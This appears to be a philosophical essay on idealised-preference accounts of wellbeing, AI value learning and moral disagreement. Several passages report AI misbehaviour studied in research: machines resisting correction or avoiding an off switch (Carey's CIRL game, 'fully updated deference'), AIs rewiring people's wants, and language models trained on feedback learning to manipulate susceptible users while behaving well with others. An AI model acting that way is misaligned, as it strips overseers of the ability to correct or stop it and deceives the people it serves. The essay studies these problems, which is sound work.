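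Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A machine that simply did what he wanted would bring him the milk.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) uses the example of Lonnie, who is dehydrated, to distinguish what a person wants from what is good for him. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no failures in reasoning about means. Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were in Lonnie's position. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, so he would want him to choose clear fluids. The definition uses what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie because he might want quite different things for himself. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no wish to learn anything, since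 he already knows it all, but he may well want Lonnie to learn more.

Railton thinks the fluids are good because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus, who knows those facts, approves of them. Railton can therefore explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller who happens to want water, soon perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

Full-information accounts hold that someone's good is what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts. Loeb (1995) calls such theories "enormously popular" and names Richard Brandt as another defender. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Some desires would not survive it because they rest on false beliefs, as Lonnie's does. Others come from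 early deprivation. A man who grew up poor may crave far more money than he has any use for, and the craving might fade if he often and vividly reminded himself of what more money would bring him.

This craving for money may by now be a terminal value. A machine with frozen values could not lose such a value in the same way. But a machine with the fixed goal of serving people's informed desires would stop helping the man get richer as soon as it learned that he would lose the craving, without any change in its own goal.

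Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B. The proposal goes well beyond correcting factual mistakes like Fred's. Yudkowsky's machine would work out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they would like to be, and had matured further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they diverged, and he wanted it to be easier to stop the machine from doing something than to make it act. He meant this as a starting point, so that people's extrapolated wishes could replace it with something better.

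Giubilini and Savulescu suggest something more modest in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). A person would tell the adviser her moral principles. It would then gather far more information than she could and tell her which choice best fits those principles. For example, a shopper who cares about both farm animals and the climate could ask which dinner to buy. They based the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no stake in the matter, but the adviser applies the user's own principles. It should be good at correcting factual errors and faulty reasoning, and it should point out where her principles conflict. But it would also give a user with cruel principles well-informed advice on how to follow them. The user makes the final decision, so she can also ignore the advice.

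### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how Lonnie-Plus could get the knowledge he is supposed to have. To compare two lives he must know what each is like for the person living it, and reading descriptions may not be enough. Living through them one after another doesn't work either. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are available, and nobody can experience that after living several of them. If we wipe his memory between lives and restore all the memories at the end, his judgment may depend on how he copes with so many at once. He might also see an ordinary life the way most people would see their own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Lonnie would be better off dead.

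Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that taking in that much information would change a person's character, perhaps beyond recognition. If Lonnie-Plus is in effect someone else, Lonnie may ask why Lonnie-Plus's wishes for him should carry any authority.

Railton anticipated some of this. In a footnote he grants that informing someone may change what we hope to measure, just as a survey can change the preferences it records. He also points out that we are often confident about how a limited change in belief would affect what someone wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief might be a long series of such small ones. If so, and if the order in which he learns things makes no difference, we could work out what the fully informed person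 would want.

A superintelligence only has to predict what Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would say, without turning Lonnie into him. But the answer may depend on the order in which Lonnie has the experiences that inform him, and ten experiences can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Suppose a man who spends a year in a monastery and then a year in a busy city ends up wanting a quiet life, but would want a busy one if he had spent those years in reverse order. Then there is no single fact about his informed wants for the machine to discover. Its designers would have to choose an order, or a way of averaging, and that choice would reflect their own values.

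Someone who accepts these objections can still justify giving Lonnie water, because few choices depend on knowing what every possible life is like. A machine could correct only the beliefs relevant to the choice at hand, in ways the person would recognise as her own reasoning. This is much less ambitious than a full-information account of a whole life, and it works best for mistakes like Lonnie's, where one missing fact explains the whole difference between what he asks for and what would help him.

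### Errors that survive all the data

The robot can recover from a mistaken starting belief if it gives the truth some probability. Suppose it begins 99% sure that the human wants staples, when she really wants paperclips. Each paperclip she makes multiplies the odds on paperclips by four, so after four in a row the robot is 72% sure that she wants paperclips and makes 90 of them. But if it begins certain that she wants staples, no number of paperclips will change its belief. It also can't learn that she wants something its designers failed to consider. If she wants drawing pins, and the robot's starting beliefs allow only for paperclips and staples, it will never make a drawing pin.

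Mistaken beliefs about human error are worse, because the robot interprets everything else through them. Suppose it wrongly thinks that people usually make the thing they don't want. After watching someone make three paperclips, it will be 98% sure that she wants staples. A real machine might make the same mistake less obviously. For example, an AI medical assistant that believed patients refuse treatment only out of fear would count every refusal as another sign of fear.

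Behaviour alone cannot reveal this mistake. A woman who wants paperclips and usually makes them acts exactly like one who wants staples but usually makes paperclips by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Even a preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right combination of wants and errors. The machine's designers therefore have to supply some assumptions about how people go wrong.

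Many researchers had hoped that uncertainty would at least make such a machine willing to accept correction. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that she wants paperclips rather than staples, and she reaches for the off switch while it is making them. It thinks she would do this 90% of the time if she wanted staples, but only 1% of the time, by accident, if she wanted paperclips. Its confidence in paperclips drops to 4%, and it stops making them. After a year of watching her, though, it may be 99.9% sure. If she reaches for the switch then, its confidence drops only to 92%, and it keeps making paperclips.

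A confident robot does no harm if it is right, but *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that we should expect it to be wrong. Once the robot has learned all it can, it behaves like a machine with an ordinary fixed goal, and that goal will be far from what people want unless its designers gave it the right starting assumptions. It might resist its designers before then, because it can foresee that it will soon know enough to manage without them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

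Some defenders of the approach reply that a good reasoner who sees a terrified crowd running for the off switch should suspect that the truth is not among the possibilities it has considered. This seems right, but a machine can reach that conclusion only if it assigns some probability to possibilities it has not thought of. It would also need some idea of what to do other than carry on with its best guess.

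*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single typing mistake could lead a machine to disobey a human. In Carey's game, the human has one of two sets of priorities, each equally likely. A risky act is worth 2 to her under the first set and −50 under the second, while a safe act is worth 1 under both. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign where they needed a minus. A machine with this fault scores the risky act at 2 under the first set and 54 under the second. It therefore takes the risk in both cases, even if it knows which priorities she has and she orders it not to.

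The worst case comes up 5% of the time and lowers her average result by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so she is better off without the machine whatever instructions she gives. In the regulator model, the typing mistake has given the machine a negative response weight, and learning about her priorities cannot repair that. If the programmers force the machine to obey an off switch, she can order the safe act and then switch the machine off, gaining 0.9 on average. But when Carey lets the machine take a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version takes it, and she is again better off without the machine.

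### Serving wants that one can change

A machine can also satisfy people's wants by changing them. Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* describes an AI with the goal "do what I want", whose score rises with how strongly the programmer wants something and how much of it he gets. If he weakly wants something that is hard to make, the AI will do better by altering him to strongly want something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and producing plenty of it. The AI understands him correctly and achieves its goal perfectly. Yudkowsky doubts that a ban on altering the programmer would work, since even talking to people changes them. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) likewise expect a machine that maximises satisfied desires to rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfies them completely, partly because their present desires conflict.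 Muehlhauser and Helm think theories based on idealised preferences are more promising.

Learning what people want differs from learning whether a well is clean, because a machine may be able to change people's wants, but testing water does not change it. A machine with that ability breaks one of the conditions of Good's theorem. Armstrong (2015) adds in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has values of its own, which may give it a reason to interfere with what it learns.

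The designers could try to rule this out by saying which of a person's wants count, those she has before the machine influences her or those she has afterward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of doing so and find a fault in each. In one of their examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now rates the exposure at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he will rate further exposure at 100.

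If the AI adds up how Bob rates each moment as it happens, exposing him to conspiracy theories gives a higher total from the third step onwards, so the AI makes him a believer. If only his final opinion counts, exposing him scores higher immediately. If only his initial wants count, the AI leaves him alone, but if he already believed the theories, it would keep him a believer and draw him back if he ever began to doubt. Likewise, an AI that had fixed on people's wants in 1600 would still be looking for witches, unless it also corrected their beliefs.

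An AI that serves a person's initial wants does not guarantee that the person keeps them. Carroll and colleagues borrow another case from Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there long after he has come to want something else. The same could happen with a goal based on idealised wants, such as Yudkowsky's, which Carroll and colleagues classify as privileging one set of preferences.

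Their most cautious proposal allows the AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to doing nothing. For Bob, this means the AI must do nothing. Yet if the conspiracy theories were replaced with reading lessons, which a child might hate at first and later be glad of, the numbers would be the same and most parents would insist on the lessons. Distinguishing the two cases requires a judgment about which influences are legitimate, and that judgment can't be derived from anyone's preferences.

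In a later experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Because the users were programs, the experiment does not show how easily real people would be manipulated, but it suggests that checking a model on typical users could miss the problem.

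*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that ordinary training collects people's preferences once and does not update them after release. A deployed model therefore keeps acting on the old preferences while its users and their society change.

### Cruel wants

Some people want others to suffer. Railton admits in a footnote that a few people may be made in such a way that cruelty is part of what is good for them. He would rather call their desires morally bad than pretend that nobody could benefit from satisfying them. On his account, a machine could do wrong by helping such a person get what is good for them.

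Counting everyone's wants gives victims some protection, because their wants count too, but not always enough. Suppose that 995 people in a town want to drive out a family of five. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and being driven out is worth −100 to each member of the family. A machine that adds up satisfied wants drives the family out, because 995 is more than 500. Now suppose the machine instead counts the wants people would have if they were informed. If 60% of the neighbours are hostile only because they wrongly believe that the family spreads disease, 398 would still want the family gone, and the machine would leave it alone. If only 40% are hostile for that reason, 597 would still want it gone, and the machine would drive the family out.

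A machine with an indirect goal can therefore correct the factual errors of the people it serves, but it adopts their value errors. Yudkowsky's rule that blocking should be easier than acting would probably protect the family, but it would also protect any minority that profits from an existing cruelty and doesn't want the machine to end it. Beings whose wants the goal leaves out, which may include crabs and pigs, have no say with or without this rule. A machine with a fixed goal of doing what is right would not adopt anyone's cruelty, but it would need some way to learn what is right.

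Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. Expected utility theory requires a person's values to be comparable on a single scale, and they argue that people's values may not be. They also argue that an agent can be rational without following the theory, and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. On this view, people who rate a chatbot's answers are judging whether each answer is a good one for an assistant to give, rather than reporting what they want, much as an examiner can recognise a good essay on a subject that bores her.

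A good human assistant refuses to help drive a family out of town, even when her employer wants it, so this proposal handles cruel requests better than a goal of satisfying wants does. It also leaves room for learning, because what a role requires in a given case depends on the facts. The problem of influence remains, because a persuasive machine could sway the negotiators as easily as it could sway Bob. The negotiators also have their own values, so they may disagree even when they know all the same facts.

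## Moral disagreement that remains once the facts are agreed

Residual disagreement is moral disagreement that remains when the parties agree on the non-moral facts. If there were very little of it, people's ultimate values would have to be similar already, and most moral errors would come from factual mistakes, unless everyone shared the same wrong values.

Several philosophers have expected very little moral disagreement to remain once the facts are agreed. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove "almost all" disagreement about the moral questions of ordinary life. Russ Shafer-Landau claimed in 2003 that it would remove a great deal of moral disagreement, provided people also stopped making mistakes about means. David Brink made a weaker claim in 1989, that many moral disagreements depend on disagreements about non-moral facts. All three are moral realists,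 who believe that people can discover moral truths that are independent of anyone's attitudes. They have to explain why whole societies have missed those truths, and ignorance of ordinary facts explains it without casting doubt on morality.

Hume had defended a similar view in "A Dialogue", which Collier (2013) discusses in *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity*. Hume imagines asking an Athenian why he killed his newborn child. The father answers that he loved it, and that the poverty it would have inherited is worse than death. He shares our concern for children but lives in different circumstances.

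*Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) argues that ignorance of non-moral facts almost always fails to explain the disagreements that should worry a moral realist most. These disagreements concern core beliefs. For example, most cultures in history have rejected the belief that race and sex do not affect a person's moral standing.

### Aristotle on slavery

Smyth's main example of the optimistic view comes from Ralph Wedgwood. Aristotle thought some forms of slavery were just, and Wedgwood attributes this to his belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that being slaves to Greeks was in their own interests. That belief is false, as any educated person can now find out. So on this reading, Aristotle's moral error came from a factual one. Smyth objects that Wedgwood gives no evidence that the belief caused Aristotle's view of slavery.

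We can test the explanation by supposing that Aristotle had his facts right. Most people today would still not let anyone own a person with a severe intellectual disability. They would appoint a guardian who had to act for that person's benefit. But Aristotle says in the *Politics* that a master rules mainly for his own advantage and benefits the slave only incidentally. So we would disagree with him even about people who really did need someone to direct their lives.

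The *Politics* also advises masters to offer slaves freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that slavery is good for them. Other slaveholding societies did not rely on Aristotle's premise. Roman jurists described slavery as contrary to nature but upheld it, and wealthy Romans bought Greek slaves to teach their children. In the United States, defenders of slavery claimed that Black people were inferior, but Southern states had made it a crime to teach slaves to read, as Frederick Douglass pointed out in 1852, and such laws would have been unnecessary if slaves could not learn.

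Facts may still have helped to end slavery, but they seem to have been of a different kind. In the late 1780s, British campaigners circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly traders packed people into the hold. Someone who already cared about suffering could learn from it whatever he believed about intelligence. Nobody has proved by Rehren and Blunden's standard that the diagram changed minds, but it is more likely to have done so than a correction to Aristotle's psychology.

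### Words that already contain a verdict

Smyth's first general objection is that many supposedly non-moral beliefs are moral beliefs in disguise. One example is the belief that a fetus is a person, since people usually decide whether to call something a "person" partly by deciding how we ought to treat it. Two people might agree about when a fetus develops a heartbeat, a working brain and the capacity to feel pain, and still disagree about whether it is a person. Smyth calls such concepts covertly moral. Both sides of the abortion debate agree that it is seriously wrong to kill a person, but explaining their moral disagreement by a disagreement about personhood only restates it.

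Smyth thinks that "human" often works the same way. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was urging Jews to believe when he wrote this, so he can't have thought that they were unable to follow an argument. The only non-moral belief behind his remark, that Jews denied the divinity of Jesus, was true, but he was wrong about how much it mattered.

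Smyth is right about Peter, and counting such cases as factual disagreements would overstate how much moral disagreement is factual. But medieval Christians also held plainly false beliefs about Jews that were clearly non-moral. During the Black Death, many accused Jews of poisoning wells. Pope Clement VI answered in 1348 that Jews were dying of the plague too, and that it had struck places where no Jews lived. Massacres continued the next year, including one in Strasbourg, where the townspeople cancelled their debts to the Jews they had killed. Perhaps people never heard the Pope's argument or did not believe it, but the cancelled debts suggest that some of them had a motive to kill whether or not the accusation was true.

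### Reasons that come after the verdict

Someone can defend a moral verdict with a false non-moral belief that isn't their actual reason for it. Smyth imagines a man who says that cockroaches are awful and we ought to exterminate them. Asked why, he answers that they spread disease. That premise can support a valid argument for his conclusion, but he probably just finds cockroaches disgusting. If someone proved to him that they spread no disease, he would still want them dead.

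Smyth draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that most moral judgments come from rapid gut reactions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. Smyth allows that such judgments may still be justified, since a gut reaction may respond to what matters, but he concludes that a stated reason is only weak evidence of what produced the judgment. He applies this to the death penalty, betting that most readers would keep their view if they learned that the other side was right about deterrence.

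Smyth allows in a footnote that someone might change his mind if he thought a single execution would prevent all future violent crime, but sets the case aside because nobody believes this. The case matters here because it suggests that such a person gives some weight to the lives executions might save, and that the plausible deterrent effects are too small to change his verdict. In the terms of the regulator model, his response weight for deterrence is low but not zero. That also fits the courses on capital punishment, where knowledge changed students' views but had little effect on support that rested on retribution.

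The evidence that gut reactions drive moral judgments is also less clear than it looks. In Haidt's best-known example, people condemn a brother and sister who sleep together once, although the story says they used contraception and no harm resulted. Many cannot defend their verdict but won't give it up. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found, in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), that many participants did not believe that no harm resulted. Their verdict may have rested on a factual belief that the experimenters thought they had removed.

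A gut reaction can depend on a belief about the world. A villager who hates her neighbour for being a witch feels the hatred at once, without reasoning her way to it, but she would stop feeling it, at least in Hume's account, if she stopped believing in witches. So when a psychologist shows that an emotion produced a moral verdict, a false belief may still have produced the emotion.

### From 75% to 6%

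To illustrate the scale of the problem, Smyth assumes that 75% of moral beliefs come from gut reactions and the other 25% mainly from non-moral beliefs. The chance that two beliefs picked at random both come from gut reactions is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that both come from non-moral beliefs is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. He infers that factual error can definitively explain away only about 6% of moral disagreements. This result depends heavily on the split he assumes.

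| Moral beliefs that come from gut reactions | Both from gut reactions | One of each | Both from non-moral beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Nobody has measured the 75%. Smyth calls it conservative because Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund, summarizing their own theory, say that it describes the great majority of moral judgments and that reasoning rarely produces one. May (2012), in *Moral judgments and intuitions*, warned that it was still unclear how intuition and reasoning interact, and whether findings about physical harm carry over to justice or care. Smyth also expects the share to be higher for core beliefs because people feel most strongly about those, which seems plausible.

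The middle column, which covers mixed disagreements, matters as much as the last one. Smyth says in a note that factual error can explain some of these disagreements but not all, and that he can't fully address them. If we use his figure of 75%, facts might account for up to 44% of disagreements.

Multiplying the two percentages also assumes that the sources of the two beliefs are independent, and they probably aren't, because two people who disagree are judging the same question. Perhaps nearly everyone judges incest by gut reaction and speed limits by their effects. In the extreme case, where both parties to a dispute always form their beliefs the same way, both beliefs would come from gut reactions in 75% of disputes and from non-moral beliefs in 25%.

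If people share many gut reactions, pairs of gut reactions will clash less often than other pairs of beliefs, so disagreements are not a random sample of pairs. Suppose pairs of gut reactions clash 20% of the time and all other pairs 40% of the time. About 9% of disagreements would then be between two factual beliefs, 52% between a factual belief and a gut reaction, and 39% between two gut reactions. If gut reactions differ sharply between cultures, the share between two gut reactions would instead be higher than random pairing would give.

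Another problem for the optimists is that two people can both base their verdicts on facts and still apply different principles. One voter may oppose executions because courts sometimes convict the innocent, while another supports them because he believes they save lives. Even if they come to agree on how often each happens, they may still differ over how many lives saved would justify one wrongful execution. So even the 6% is not a minimum. I think the arithmetic shows that a modest role for gut reactions refutes Boyd's "almost all", but it doesn't establish what the share is.

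### Birds on strings

To find out how much moral disagreement remains once people agree on the facts, researchers have to ask people who disagree what they believe the facts are. Richard Brandt did this among the Hopi of the American Southwest in the 1940s and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Anthropologists had recorded many unfamiliar moral codes, but usually not whether the people who held them also had unfamiliar beliefs about the world.

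According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that they seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but his informants neither thought that animals feel no pain nor expected the birds to be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" towards animal suffering.

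Michele Moody-Adams disputes this in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argues that an act gets its meaning from the culture around it, so we can't be certain that a Hopi and an outsider who watch a child with a bird are judging the same thing. In the encyclopedia entry, John Doris, Stephen Stich and their co-authors reply that if fieldwork is that unreliable, it can't support the optimists either. They also think careful interviews can overcome the difficulty.

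Her other objection seems to me more damaging. White Americans also tolerated great cruelty to animals, for example on factory farms, and Collier adds that, by Brandt's own account, Hopi adults often scolded the children. It is therefore doubtful that the two groups disagreed much. But this does not support the view that facts would improve matters. If both groups knew that animals suffer and let it happen anyway, they may have shared a value error, which a survey of disagreements would never find.

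### Insults in the American South

Many philosophers think the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen supplied better evidence. In *Culture of Honor* (1996) they argued that white Southerners have kept a code under which a man must answer an insult, violently if necessary, or seem weak enough to bully. They traced the code to settlers from remote parts of Britain who had lived by herding. Animals are easy to steal, and where there was no effective law, a fearsome reputation protected the herd.

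In Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, Southerners were almost twice as likely as Midwesterners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. Nisbett and Cohen also sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictional job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

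In a laboratory study at the University of Michigan, a man bumped into some white male students in a corridor and called them "asshole". Among Southerners he insulted, levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85%, compared with about 40% among Southerners he left alone. Northerners' levels rose by between 35% and 40% whether or not he insulted them.

Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stich argue that this disagreement would survive full information. Northerners and Southerners agree that the word is an insult and that the applicant's fiancée had been unfaithful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, both groups have police to protect them and live in similar economic conditions, so, unlike Hume's Athenian, they are not applying a shared principle to different circumstances. Southern states give people more freedom to use violence in self-defence,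 but Doris, Stich and their co-authors on the encyclopedia entry think such laws reflect the code as well as reinforcing it. Cross and Uskul (2022) describe research on cultures of honour outside the United States, around the Mediterranean, in Latin America and in parts of South Asia.

Collier replies that the two groups do disagree about facts. When Nisbett and Cohen questioned their participants afterwards, Southerners thought an insult affected their own reputation, while Northerners thought it reflected only on the man who delivered it. Southerners were also more likely to think that a man who let an insult pass would lose standing, and that the code keeps order. Collier thinks the code no longer keeps order, because it seems to raise the South's homicide rate. He expects fully informed people would agree.

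Some of this disagreement is probably factual. But a Southerner who says that he will lose standing may be right about his own town, and so have no error to correct. Collier also doesn't show that people who accepted the homicide figures would give up the code. Doris, Stich and their co-authors note that some might accept more deaths for the sake of honour. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the theory that honour norms are a strategy of deterrence. If people don't value honour as a deterrent, proof that it fails to deter gives them little reason to abandon it. The useful experiment would inform Southerners about homicide and measure their attitudes before and after, as researchers have done with the death penalty.

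Other critics doubt that there is a clash. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, suggest that Southerners may only be readier to forgive violence, or may approve of it a little more. Fraser and Hauser prefer the example of rural Mayan people in Mexico, who did not judge harmful acts worse than failures to prevent the same harm, although urban Mayans nearby did. A 2016 study of ten societies also found that some gave an agent's intentions great weight and others almost none.

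### The magistrate and the mob

*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) describes unpublished data from another experiment, which checked participants' factual beliefs directly. Chinese and American undergraduates read about a town where a riot will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities don't know who did it and frame an innocent man. American students tended to say that this was wrong, and Chinese students that it was right. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the man would suffer or whether riots would have caused suffering.

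Fitzpatrick notes that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople for what happened to the innocent man, so they probably cared about him. Collier similarly says that both groups value individuals and social peace but rank them differently when they conflict. He counts this as a success for Hume because the basic values are universal. But if an agent's values never change, learning facts won't remove a difference in ranking any more than it would remove a difference in the values themselves. Two regulators who both care about health and industry will always set different limits if one gives health twice the weight the other does.

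Fitzpatrick's own explanation is that people absorb their group's norms without thinking and rarely compare them with their other beliefs. They might agree if they adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Smyth answers that the realist's belief in equality came from his culture in the same way. The realist may say that anyone who reflected properly would share it, but that is a conjecture about hypothetical people. Smyth compares him to someone who sees a red object under a red light and defends his belief that it is red by saying that people might see it as red in daylight.

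Reflection would expose faulty reasoning, which belongs in the same category as factual error. But people who start with different rankings of values could each make their views consistent and still disagree.

Moral philosophers have presumably reflected on moral questions more than anyone else. Sampson points out in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that they also have more time than most people to look up the facts, and that their disagreements are therefore harder for a realist to explain away. They agree that pain is bad but disagree about eating meat and about whether killing is worse than letting die. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up on agreement because people have studied ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. Philosophers also have biases and gaps in their knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers confident estimates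 of how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions premature, partly because nobody has settled which influences on a moral view, such as emotion, count as distortions.

### Guessing what people would want if they knew more

Political scientists have tried to estimate statistically how opinions would change if everyone were well informed. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus did this for American policy opinions, using large surveys that record people's opinions and personal characteristics and test their knowledge of politics. He used a regression to estimate how opinion varies with knowledge among otherwise similar people, separately for different kinds of people. He then used it to predict what opinions people would hold if everyone had the top knowledge score and their other characteristics stayed the same.

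Suppose a survey asks about raising a tax, and half of the respondents are poor and half rich.

| Group | Share well informed | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Rich | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Actual support is 46% among the poor and 34% among the rich, or 40% overall. Support among the well-informed respondents alone is also 40%, because most of them are rich. The regression method predicts that if everyone were well informed, support would be 70% among the poor and 30% among the rich, or 50% overall. The gap between the two groups would widen from 12 points to 40. In this example, information reveals a conflict of interest that ignorance had hidden.

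Real shifts are usually smaller. Althaus's simulated changes in overall opinion were typically between five and ten percentage points, enough on some questions to give the other side a majority. Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) applied a similar method to six presidential elections. The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten points from what the method predicted for a fully informed voter. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters.

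The weak step is the assumption that an uninformed poor person, once informed, would think like the informed poor people in the survey. People who follow politics may differ in their curiosity, their friends or what they already cared about, and the regression's estimate of the effect of knowledge would include the effects of these differences. Some may also have learned about politics because they already held strong opinions.

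Tests of political knowledge also usually ask about matters such as which party controls Congress, rather than the facts that bear on a particular policy. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen people such facts, for example that crime had been falling or that foreign aid took up a tiny share of the federal budget, and their views on prison spending and foreign aid changed. The effect was greatest among people who already knew a lot about politics, whom the regression method treats as needing no more information.

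Neither method measures how much *moral* disagreement rests on false beliefs. A large shift in opinion can leave the amount of disagreement almost unchanged. In the example, two people picked at random would disagree about the tax 48% of the time before being informed and 50% afterwards.

### What this implies for a superintelligence

Smyth deliberately leaves aside disagreement among ideal reasoners. He says actual human diversity is "no evidence whatsoever" about whether they would disagree, since we can't know what they would believe. That is too strong, because if a dispute persists as people learn more, we have at least some reason to expect it to continue. But most of the evidence here is about people who are tired, partisan or defending what they already do, and a superintelligence might be none of these things.

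Much of Smyth's case would not apply to a machine that worked out its verdicts from its values and beliefs, without inventing reasons afterwards. If one of the beliefs it used was false, correcting that belief could change the verdict.

We can infer little from human disagreement about how large an AI's remaining error would be. People belong to one species, grow up in families and depend on each other. Even the Chinese and American students cared about the same two things. An AI need not share any of this, so its remaining disagreement with all of us could be far larger than ours with one another. Learning the facts could remove 90% of the disagreement among humans and none of the disagreement between humans and a paperclip maximiser.

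Human disagreement matters more directly if the machine's fixed goal is to do what informed people would want. It could then predict how each person would judge after learning the facts, and so estimate the share of disagreement that surveys have failed to measure. Where informed people still differed, as the two groups of students might, it would need a rule for whose ranking to follow. It would face the same difficulty with any instruction containing a word that seems factual but depends on a moral judgment. A machine told to protect every person could learn every fact about embryos without learning whether its designers meant to include them, and the designers may disagree.

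## Facts that undermine the concepts in which values are stated

A machine whose designers told it to protect every person would face difficulties besides embryos. Suppose it learns how to build a scanner that records every cell of a woman in London, destroys her body and assembles an exact replica in Tokyo. The replica remembers her childhood and carries on with her plans. The machine knows what happens to each atom but may still be unable to tell whether the scanner moves the woman or kills her. Its designers never considered this case because they assumed that a person lives in one body until death.

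Some discoveries change the concepts an agent uses, whereas learning that crabs feel pain changes only a belief about crabs. An agent's ontology is the set of things in its picture of the world, and its values refer to some of these things, such as persons, pain or property. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it learns that the things its values refer to do not exist as it had conceived them. For example, people who want to prevent painful feelings would face one if they learned that illusionists are right about consciousness.

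Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may not include atoms, and its definition of temperature would then no longer apply. A goal about the agent's own sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the outside world, and an agent that cares only about readings may tamper with its sensors.

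### From four cells to five

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells, but its utility function gives numbers for only four.

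De Blanc's procedure looks for a mapping from each cell in the new model to a cell in the old one, or to several old cells with probabilities attached. The value of a new cell is the average value of the old cells it maps to. To choose the mapping, the procedure also looks for a second one from old cells to new ones, and tests the two together.

1. Start from a new cell, translate it into the old model, take a step there and translate the result back. This should agree as closely as possible with what the new model predicts for the same step.
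2. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to predict steps in the old one.
3. Check that a cell and its translation lead the agent to expect to see the same things.
4. Add up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and search for the pair of mappings with the smallest total.

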